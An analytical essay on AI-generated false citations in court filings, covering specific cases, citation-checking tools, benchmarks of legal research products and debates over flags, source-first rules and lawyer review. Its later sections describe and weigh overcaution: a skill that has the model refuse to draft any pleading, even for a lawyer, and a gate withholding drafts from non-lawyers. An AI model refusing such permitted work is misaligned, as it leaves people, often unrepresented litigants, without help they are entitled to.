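A mark protects the signer only while it stays in the document, and one of the best-known AI citation cases began when a mark was lost. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a political commentator and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law that makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to spread deepfakes (realistic fakes, often made with AI) to influence an election. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended the law with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*.

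Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to survey the research and draft much of his declaration's substance, as Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) recounts. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints his account. For two paragraphs, he had written bullet points ending with "[cite]", a reminder to add a reference. He believes he pasted these into GPT-4o with the reminders still in them and asked for a short paragraph. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with invented citations. He then edited the declaration extensively, but with no "[cite]" left to prompt him, he missed both invented citations. He already knew the articles he had meant to cite, and had co-written one of them.

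This is Hancock's reconstruction, and he could not remember his exact prompts. The plaintiffs' lawyers doubted it. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), they asked how an expert could edit a text extensively without noticing articles he could never have read, and noted that ChatGPT's saved history would show what he had typed. Judge Laura Provinzino found the explanation plausible.

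She excluded the declaration anyway, on 10 January 2025, because the fake citations "shatter[ed]" Hancock's credibility with the court. She did not object to his using AI for research, but she was troubled that he normally checked references with citation software when he wrote academic articles and had not done so for a statement under penalty of perjury. Ellison still defeated the motion. The judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and an appeal court upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

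Hancock's case shows how easily any plain-text mark can be lost when someone runs a draft through a model again, though the mark there was his own placeholder and not an assistant's flag. A mark such as "[cite]" is also ambiguous, because a person reads it as a note that something is missing, but a model may respond by supplying a citation. A longer mark, such as "no source found; leave this gap open", would be harder to misread.

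Correcting the declaration led to another dispute. Hancock wanted to replace one invented article with an editorial he had co-written, to support his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted a passage in which the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. On their reading, the editorial only speculates that deepfakes could do more harm. Hancock maintained that it explains why people may trust misleading video more. The judge excluded the declaration, so she never decided who was right. The dispute shows that someone can fill a marked gap with a real source without settling whether the source supports the claim.

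A draft that starts with sound citations can also end up with false ones. In *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe International*, a lawyer put authorities found on Westlaw into a reply brief, then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar and awkward sentences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) links the brief's invented citations to that editing. A record of each case's source made before the editing would not have covered citations that appeared during it.

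The practical answer is to bar an assistant from changing marks or citations without saying so. After each edit, software can compare the new draft with the old one and list every citation that is new, has changed or has lost its mark, without relying on a model's judgment. This would have exposed both of Hancock's invented articles if he had run the paragraphs through such a tool.

### Whether readers act on warnings

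Even marks that survive every edit are useless if the signer stops noticing them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting wrong answers or handing over decisions inappropriately. People are especially prone to this when an answer agrees with what they already believe. A litigator is at particular risk because she asks for cases that support her client and is pleased to get them.

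*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a paper on how people check advice from AI, cites a randomised controlled trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". That result is strong evidence against relying on a general warning, such as a notice at the bottom of the screen. It is weaker evidence against flagging a single citation, because a flag gives the reader a reason to stop at a particular sentence.

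Polished writing may also make warnings less effective. The same paper describes an experiment with 900 participants and 600 debates, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about the people it was debating. The paper treats this as evidence that fluent text suppresses scepticism. But an experiment on political opinions is weak evidence about whether readers will accept a case citation, and the personal information may explain much of the effect.

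Other research suggests that designs that make people think can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) found this for "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Neither result concerns legal citations, but both suggest that a warning should give the signer something to do besides read it.

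One of Anthropic's plugins already resembles a forcing function. By default, its clinic instructions have Claude provide a structure, ask the student to draft each section, and offer to write a section only after the student has tried. A practising lawyer is unlikely to accept that for a whole brief, but she might accept a smaller version in which she can clear a flag only by pasting in the sentence of the opinion that supports her point. She would have to open the case to do this, though she could still paste carelessly.

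### Whether specific, ranked flags work better

Supporters of flags reply that people ignore warnings because there are too many of them and they all look alike. A selective flag should help. Suppose a brief has 40 citations. Ten came from the model's memory, and two of those are false. The other 30 came from a database, and one of them does not support the sentence that cites it. The signer has time to read ten opinions. If only the ten recalled cases are flagged and she reads those, she finds two of the three errors. If all 40 are flagged in the same way and she picks ten at random, she finds 0.75 errors on average.

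The flags also draw her attention away from the remaining error, which is among the database citations. Ranking the citations can reduce this risk if the ranking is based on more than where each case came from. A database case that the main argument depends on should rank above a recalled case in a footnote about procedure.

Anthropic's plugins don't always use flags selectively. In the litigation plugin, Anthropic wants the expert-review mark "used liberally" on anything that involves much judgment. The clinic instructions tell Claude to mark every legal assertion in a draft as a hypothesis. Those marks are accurate, and they may suit students who are learning to check legal claims. But most sentences in a brief assert law or fact, so a lawyer could receive a draft with a mark in nearly every line.

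Awesome Copilot's *Doublecheck*, a plugin for Microsoft's Copilot, ranks its warnings, which lets readers focus on the claims that need attention. It extracts the factual claims from a text, searches the web for sources and then rereads the text on the assumption that it contains errors. It rates each claim "verified", "plausible", "unverified", "disputed" or "fabrication risk". It automatically produces a full report for text with case citations and does not check casual conversation.

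*Doublecheck* acknowledges that "verified" means only that the tool found a supporting source, which may be wrong or misread. "Unverified" may mean only that the source is behind a paywall, which is common for case law. The paper also notes that the ratings come from the same type of model that may have written the text, so they depend partly on how well a model can judge its own work. *Doublecheck* shows that developers can build ranked flags, but it does not show that readers act on them.

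The evidence for the supporters' reply is therefore indirect. General warnings do badly, and some designs that demand thought do better, so it is plausible that a few specific flags would work better than a blanket notice. A direct test would have to count the errors left in finished documents. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a good template. The researchers gave people three kinds of timed task and planted plausible misinformation in the model's answers. The task filled one half of the screen, and the other half held the model and a search engine, so participants could check what they read. The researchers logged participants' actions and measured how far the planted errors influenced their final submissions.

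To test whether flags help, researchers could give lawyers the same flawed brief in four versions: with no marks, with a mark on every citation, with marks only on recalled cases, and with a ranked table. They should plant unsupported citations among the database cases as well as invented ones among the recalled cases. Otherwise the test would measure how well flags direct attention to the recalled cases, but not whether they lead lawyers to overlook errors in the database cases.

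They should also watch what the lawyers do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust in a system from reliance on it, and measures both how often people use its predictions and how much they say they rely on it. A lawyer may sincerely say that she distrusts the assistant and still file what it wrote. The finished brief alone doesn't show whether she read a case or just deleted the mark, because the citation looks the same either way, but a log of which opinions she opened would.

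## The view that an assistant should cite only sources it has opened

Supporters of the source-first rule think an assistant should leave a case it remembers out of the draft until it has opened and read the opinion, even if it would flag the case for verification.

The best argument for this view is that a model can't open a case that doesn't exist. Invented citations come from the model's memory. If the model has to fetch an opinion before citing it, it will search for *Orlin v. Pace*, the invented case in the tenant's brief, find nothing, and leave it out. This check doesn't rely on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

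Flags can also depend on where a citation came from rather than on confidence, as Anthropic's do. But a flagged draft still contains any false citation, and the signer has to remove it. The source-first rule is also easier to enforce, because software can log every document the assistant opens and reject any citation that isn't in the log.

Reading the opinion should also reduce unsupported citations, which appear in a large share of the recorded court cases. How much it reduces them depends on how well the model reads, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

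### A brief-drafting skill that follows the rule

A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task. OpenAI describes it as a workflow that covers when to call tools, in what order, and what to do with incomplete results. OpenAI's plugin repository includes a skill for drafting briefs, and Tessl's *draft-brief* reproduces its text. The skill relies on Midpage, a legal research service, and forbids the model to supply any rule, holding, quotation or fact in the record from memory.

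Suppose the tenant's lawyer uses it (the results here are invented). The model first searches for cases from courts whose decisions bind the judge. It looks for cases on whether a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict. The results include short highlights, which the model may use to choose cases but may never quote. It can also search a promising opinion for particular words with a tool called findInOpinion, but the cases are still only candidates for citation at this stage.

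To cite *Dunmore v. Vance*, the model must run the opinion through another tool, analyzeOpinion, with a question about the exact point in dispute. The tool returns a list of propositions the opinion supports, each with a quotation and a link, and a second list headed doesNotAddress. If "how many months of late rent are enough" is on the second list, the model may not cite *Dunmore* for a six-month rule, however close the language looks. It may still cite the case for what the court said about the lease. The tool also separates the court's central holding from background discussion, and the majority's opinion from a dissent, so the model doesn't present one as the other.

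If no binding case states a six-month rule, the model must report that as a finding. It may not fill the gap with a case from another state or on a different point. The lawyer then knows she has to argue by analogy, which is more useful to her than a confident citation to *Orlin*. Tessl's *draft long form memo*, a skill for neutral legal memos in the same repository, treats an unsettled question as an answer.

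The skill has two weak points. The ban on citing unanalysed cases is a written instruction, so the model could skip the analysis unless a log and a program enforce the ban. The analysis can also be wrong, because it is itself a reading of the opinion, presumably by another model. The skill also tells the model to make each argument dense with citations and to look for the most favourable cases with "devastating language", which may encourage it to read opinions generously.

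### What a match in CourtListener proves

An assistant can also check citations against CourtListener. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a program called Eyecite finds the citations in a text and reduces each to its volume, series abbreviation and page. CourtListener then looks for a decision that matches all three and returns a code.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
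|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has a matching decision | 576 U.S. 644, which is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | More than one decision matches | 1 H. 150, where "H." can mean an Ohio, Hawaii or New York series |
| 404 | The citation has a valid form, but the database has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 400 | No known series has that abbreviation | 33 Umbrella 422 |

A 200 response shows that some decision has that volume and page, but it may not be the decision named in the brief. When Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT models, they received a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears. A lookup by number alone would accept that citation. The service also returns the name of the case it finds, so a program can catch the error by comparing the two names.

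The match doesn't confirm that the quotations and pincites are accurate, that the case supports the claim it is cited for, or that it is still good law. O'Diah, in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality*, lists a free citator as work in progress.

A citation can be real even if CourtListener's lookup returns a 404. Liu and colleagues' test set for citation checkers contained 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. When asked to find fakes, Qwen3.5 wrongly flagged 65.9% of these and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5, the stronger model, more often looked elsewhere before deciding. The lookup also skips statutes and law journals, so a brief that cites an invented statute could pass.

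To satisfy the source-first rule, the assistant still has to open the opinion.

### Retrieval tools in 2024

The rule works only as well as the model reads the sources it opens. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research products that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Their study is the source of the 17% to 33% range that Demir cites. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the range applies to products that the vendors have since updated or replaced.

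Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main tests, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a database. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results came out.

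The researchers marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. It counted as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no source for its main points. Another marker, who had not seen the original marks, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | Hallucinations involving a reasoning error |
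|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but many of their errors came from misreading real documents. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. It also stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and cited the very case that overruled it.

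Some errors did involve invention. Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently drawing on a 1996 decision it had retrieved. These products didn't strictly enforce the source-first rule, because a model given documents can still add things from memory. Checking every quoted rule against its text would have caught this error, but not the one about *Robers*, a real case that was described incorrectly.

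Ask Practical Law AI did not fully answer 62% of the questions, largely because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. When it did answer, its answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Frequent refusals to answer are therefore not evidence that a tool's other answers are sound.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they don't present the 17% to 33% range as the error rate in everyday use. They counted a whole answer as wrong if it contained one false statement, which put Westlaw's longer answers at a disadvantage. They also had to infer the causes of errors, because the vendors don't show exactly which text the model receives. Still, the study establishes that a link to a real document is weak evidence that the document supports the answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the researchers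 pointed out that a tool linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard.

### What newer tests show

In July 2025 Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, tested three specialist tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working without generative AI on 200 US legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports that the specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers averaged 71%. The specialist tools scored 76% for the quality of their sources, and ChatGPT scored 70%.

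Midpage, the service behind the brief-drafting skill, was one of the three specialist tools. On eight questions it reported that it couldn't find the right documents. ChatGPT did the same on eight questions, but then answered from memory. The graders sometimes gave these answers partial credit, although the source-first rule forbids them. For a lawyer exploring a question, such an answer may be more helpful than none.

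These results are encouraging for ordinary research but are weaker evidence about briefs, because Vals AI did not test finding sources for a particular argument. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis also did not take part in the study.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both companies' tools for comparing the law of all 50 states in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often. When asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, it returned statutes about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI answered yes too rarely and found only 29% of the laws it should have found.

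STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83%. The researchers then checked its 181 apparent false positives by hand and found that in 135 the tool was right and the government lawyers had missed a law, which raised its score to 92%. They didn't fully recheck the commercial tools, but in a sample of 47 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives, only five were correct. Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because its query box took only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

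Errors from newer products have reached the courts as well. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One participant in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, described asking such tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case, "but when you read the case", it didn't support the answer.

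Vendors publish their own tests. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel and designed the benchmark, so the test can't replace an independent one.

Nobody can calculate a trend from these studies, because they used different tasks, tools and scoring. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same criticism of legal AI research generally, and adds that evaluations appear slowly while the tools change fast. By mid-2025, several products outperformed unaided lawyers on ordinary questions. But the most worrying error of 2024, citing a real source for something it doesn't say, still occurred in 2026.

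### A real article under the wrong name

An assistant can also get a citation wrong after somebody has found and read the source. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In 2025 the two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's past conversations Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's sampling expert cited an article from *The American Statistician*, and the publishers' lawyers told the court that no such article existed.

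The article existed, and Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins had found it through Google. One of them gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Dukanovic (2025) told the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. Her colleagues then opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the expert and corrected the volume and page numbers, but didn't notice that the title and authors were wrong.

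In reply, Concord Music (2025) questioned how Claude could have ignored the details of an article it had been given. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a person had found a real article, and considered the problem serious but less grave than it first appeared. She still called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", and did not see how a manual check could miss a completely different title. She struck the paragraph and found that the error undermined the credibility of the expert's whole written declaration.

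It is unclear from Dukanovic's account whether Claude opened the link. If it didn't, the source-first rule would have prevented the error, because Claude would have had to read the article or decline to format the citation. If it did, it followed the rule and still made the error. In both cases, the remedy is for software to copy the title, authors and numbers from the source's record, so that no model has to retype them.

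### Sources the assistant cannot open or does not find

The rule causes the most difficulty when the lawyer needs a source that the assistant can't open. US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues report that the federal courts' filing system charges by the page and that commercial databases can bill up to $100 for a query. Free collections have gaps, especially for obscure cases that appear only under a commercial database's own number. They also lack the official page numbers, so an assistant may read a case and still be unable to confirm a pincite. A tenant with no subscription could get a less well-supported brief than his landlord from the same assistant. In Canada the difference would be smaller, because a free public database covers every court and is generally complete for decisions after 2001.

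Under this view, an assistant connected only to CourtListener, a database of US case law, would also have to leave an English judgment out of a brief, even if it remembered the judgment correctly.

A sensible compromise is for the assistant to leave a case it remembers but hasn't opened out of the brief, and mention it to the lawyer in a separate message as something to look for. If she finds the opinion and uploads it, the assistant can read and cite it. This still gives her the lead that people who favor flagging unopened sources want her to have.

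A brief can also mislead when every citation in it is sound, because the assistant never opened the cases on the other side. The duty of candour in Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer to tell the court about binding authority she knows is directly against her client if the opponent hasn't mentioned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should count omitted authority as well as cited authority, and should check whether a case applies in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at that stage of the proceedings.

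To try to deal with this, the brief-drafting skill requires the model to search each issue from the opponent's point of view and analyse the case the opponent is likely to lead with. It keeps rewording its searches until they return the same leading cases.

But repeated results may only reflect the limits of the search engine. If a database lacks a case, or the court used unusual words, every version of the query can miss it. STARA missed 69 provisions in Afane and colleagues' test, partly because keyword filters had removed laws with unexpected wording before they reached the model. People miss things too, as the government's own survey showed. An omission is harder to catch than a false citation because the signer has nothing to look up.

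When an assistant reports that no authority exists, it is reporting the result of a search. It should say which database and courts it searched, what it searched for and when. If it writes "No binding case found in CourtListener for this state" instead of "there is no binding case", the lawyer has a reason to try Westlaw.

### Sources that are themselves wrong

Opening a source does not help if the source is false. Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried the text of *Varghese*, the invented decision from *Mata v. Avianca*, and an assistant that opened it there could have cited it without breaking the rule. Both companies now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations. By 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library had counted 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same volume and page.

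At least one judge has cited fake cases, so even a genuine opinion can contain an invented authority. An assistant that copies a citation from an opinion has read the opinion but not the cited case, so the rule has to apply to each cited case separately.

A court's description of an earlier case can also be out of date. In a preliminary test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law. It relied on a real decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, for its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, but the US Supreme Court had since overruled *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Lexis showed a favourable citator symbol beside it, so a reader had to check the status of *Casey* as well to find the problem.

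### Putting the source in front of the signer

Supporters of the rule propose to address many of these errors by making each citation quick to check. The assistant can link every citation to the opinion, or attach a copy when the signer has no subscription. STARA linked each positive answer to a specific statute, so Afane and colleagues could review all 181 disputed answers, and they found that most were right. Westlaw AI's long answers were slower to check because they mixed relevant and irrelevant provisions.

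The assistant can also add a note beside the draft that quotes the passage it relied on. Software can confirm that the words appear in the opinion, and the signer can compare them with the sentence in the brief. In the *Second Life* example, the passage begins "Linden announced that it would recognize", which shows that the court was reporting the defendant's words.

A passage can still mislead when the important part of the source is elsewhere. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a decision that discusses it. A quotation from that discussion would have looked like good support, but the court struck the law down in the same decision. The note should give the outcome of the case along with the passage.

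Because editing and formatting can introduce new errors, the last check has to cover the finished document. Software can compare each case name with its volume and page, and each quotation with the text of the opinion. It could also check an article's title and authors, which would have caught the mistake in *Concord*.

It takes judgment to decide whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, and AI checkers are useful but unreliable at this. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 84.0% of the misrepresented cases and 82.6% of the altered quotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong pincites. It also ran out of its allotted steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, although half of them contained no more than two citations. A checker that starts with the opinions already on file would use fewer steps searching. But fewer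 than half of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so a signer who followed up every warning would spend much of her time on sound citations.

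## The view that a filing should wait for a professional reviewer

Flags and links to sources help only a reader who can check the sources. A litigator who sees a case marked as unchecked looks it up, but a tenant who represents himself may not understand the mark or know how to read an opinion, and may file the draft unchanged. Supporters of professional review conclude that he shouldn't file anything an assistant has drafted until a lawyer has reviewed it.

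Self-represented litigants also bear the penalty, since Rule 11 applies to them as well as to lawyers. TechRound reports that a federal judge in Illinois fined a plaintiff $1,500 in March 2026 for complaints containing invented cases, and it counts at least 24 self-represented litigants fined over their use of AI since mid-2023. That is few compared with the hundreds in Charlotin's database, so losing a good claim or defence is probably a greater danger than a fine.

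Professional review can also catch problems other than bad citations. A lawyer may notice that a deadline has passed, or that a detail the client thought trivial decides the case. An assistant knows only what the user tells it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers give models very different material from what a lawyer would provide, and that models do worse when their input is poor. If so, high scores on legal benchmarks overstate the help these people get.

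### A gate before the draft

The brief drafter from Agnostic Skills for Legal, adapted from Claude for Legal, has a step called the Non-Lawyer Filing Gate. If the user identifies as a non-lawyer, or hasn't pasted in a profile of a legal practice, the model asks whether an attorney will review the brief before filing. If the answer is no, the model withholds the section until the user returns with an attorney's explicit sign-off. Meanwhile, it writes a one-page briefing to take to an attorney, covering what the user wants to file, the authorities the draft would rely on, the choices about which arguments to press, and questions to ask before filing.

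The briefing would be useful to a legal aid lawyer who has ten minutes for each client. It may still name an invented case, but the lawyer can check whether the case exists. The gate is weak because anyone who answers yes gets the draft. An honest user has to find a lawyer willing to approve a section that doesn't exist yet, although the lawyer could judge a marked draft more easily.

Anthropic's original plugins probably don't work this way. Agnostic Skills for Legal lists four disciplines carried over verbatim from them, and the gate is not among them. The introduction to a modified copy of Anthropic's repository describes "explicit gates before anything is filed, sent, or relied on", which puts them after the drafting. Anthropic's instructions for law school clinics follow that order. They include a template for answering an eviction claim, but every court filing must go to the supervising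 attorney before it leaves the clinic. This evidence is indirect, and Anthropic's own brief drafter could have a stricter step.

According to the copy on Tessl, OpenAI's brief-drafting skill instead requires the model to decline to draft complaints and other pleadings. An answer to an eviction claim is a pleading, so a model following the skill would refuse to draft one for a tenant's lawyer as well as for the tenant.

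### Pressure from licensing laws

US states bar unlicensed people from practising law for others, though people may represent themselves. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant. The court saw the licensing rule as protecting the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders" (recounted in Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). People who think a filing should wait for a professional reviewer have much the same worry about chatbots.

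A federal court in Chicago now has to decide whether an Illinois licensing law applies to an AI assistant. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it because of the release she had signed. According to Nippon Life, the insurer, she uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. According to the complaint described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then to start a new lawsuit.

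Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. It wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

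In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but denies that it can have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse a court. These claims are compatible, since a book of legal forms is helpful and has no intent, though Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself. Nippon Life has a better reply, that OpenAI made the tool and is responsible for it. But Nippon Life may have chosen the wrong statute, because it relies on a law written for unlicensed individuals, and Illinois has had a separate ban on corporations providing legal services since 1917.

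The alleged filings included one fabricated citation, but Nippon Life objects mainly to the number of filings in a case it had settled. An assistant that opened every source it cited could have written nearly all of them. Dela Torre had also already rejected a professional's advice. A review requirement would have mattered only if ChatGPT had refused to draft without a lawyer's approval.

As a narrower remedy, a judge can forbid people who keep filing meritless suits from starting another without permission. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, advises businesses to seek such orders only when there is a documented pattern of abuse. The orders require review only for people who have misused the courts.

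New York's legislature has considered a much broader rule. Senate Bill 7263 would make a company that runs a chatbot liable for damage from "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Users could sue, and telling them that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. A company that only licenses the underlying model to others would be exempt. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill covers far more than impersonating a lawyer and leaves courts to guess what is lawful.

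The bill had not become law by September 2026. The Senate amended it on 26 May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The amendment may have changed some of those details. The Assembly's matching bill was awaiting a vote. If New York enacts the broad version, even requiring professional review might not protect a company, because a briefing that tells a tenant which arguments to raise with a lawyer could count as substantive advice.

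OpenAI's usage rules, as quoted by AI Law Wiki, already prohibit legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The rules govern how customers may use the product, but they don't stop the model from answering, and this wording doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. A tenant who asks ChatGPT to draft an answer to an eviction claim may be breaking the rule without having read it.

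*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, by the legal reformers Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, instead proposes that the authorities who enforce licensing laws publish policies on when they will not prosecute AI legal services. A developer could then help people without lawyers, knowing when it would be safe from prosecution. These policies would not by themselves bind a private company like Nippon Life.

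### The access-to-justice case

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*, reports that Anthropic says roughly 80% of civil litigants appear in court without a lawyer. For most of them, a rule that a lawyer must review their filing first amounts to a refusal to help. Sonja Ebron runs Courtroom5, which makes tools for people representing themselves and has connected those tools to Claude at no extra cost to users. She argues that most people learn about their legal rights too late to use them, and that Claude can reach people when they are "scared and searching for answers".

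The Free Law Project built CourtListener on the belief that the law belongs to everyone. O'Diah, writing for the organisation, says that connecting the database to an assistant lets people see what the other side has filed in their case and find similar decisions. She doesn't claim that this solves the problem of access to the law. The connector is currently most useful to people who already know how to work with legal data, and she insists on human judgment for high-stakes decisions.

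Defenders of self-represented litigants also object to how critics describe these litigants. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* accuses two economists of blaming people for using the one resource they can afford. On this view, it is fair to compare an AI draft with what the person would have filed alone, which may be nothing, but not with what a good lawyer would write.

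Anthropic's 80% figure may be closer to the truth in state and local courts than in federal courts, where self-represented plaintiffs brought about 17% of recent civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, including most evictions, and self-representation has long been common there.

### More filings, but not more success per case

Two studies from 2026 examine self-representation in federal court since ChatGPT appeared. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that self-represented people's share of cases had stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in simpler types of cases, such as civil rights and foreclosure. In a random sample of 1,600 complaints, an AI detector flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

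Outcome rates barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. This increase is the best evidence here for the access-to-justice argument, although a defendant may also pay to settle a weak claim just to get rid of it.

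Courts also have more work. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per self-represented case rose by 38%, but entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

Georgetown Law's two objections to Shah and Levy are not very strong. It says they ignore the economy, but the self-represented share didn't change during the Great Recession. It also says their detection software is suspect, but the software wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy do say that they can't prove AI caused the rise.

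Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints that look AI-written with others from the same period. He couldn't observe who had used AI, so he scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how many words typical of AI it contained. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, without a court form, he found:

| | Looks AI-written | Does not |
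|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff is a first-time filer in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

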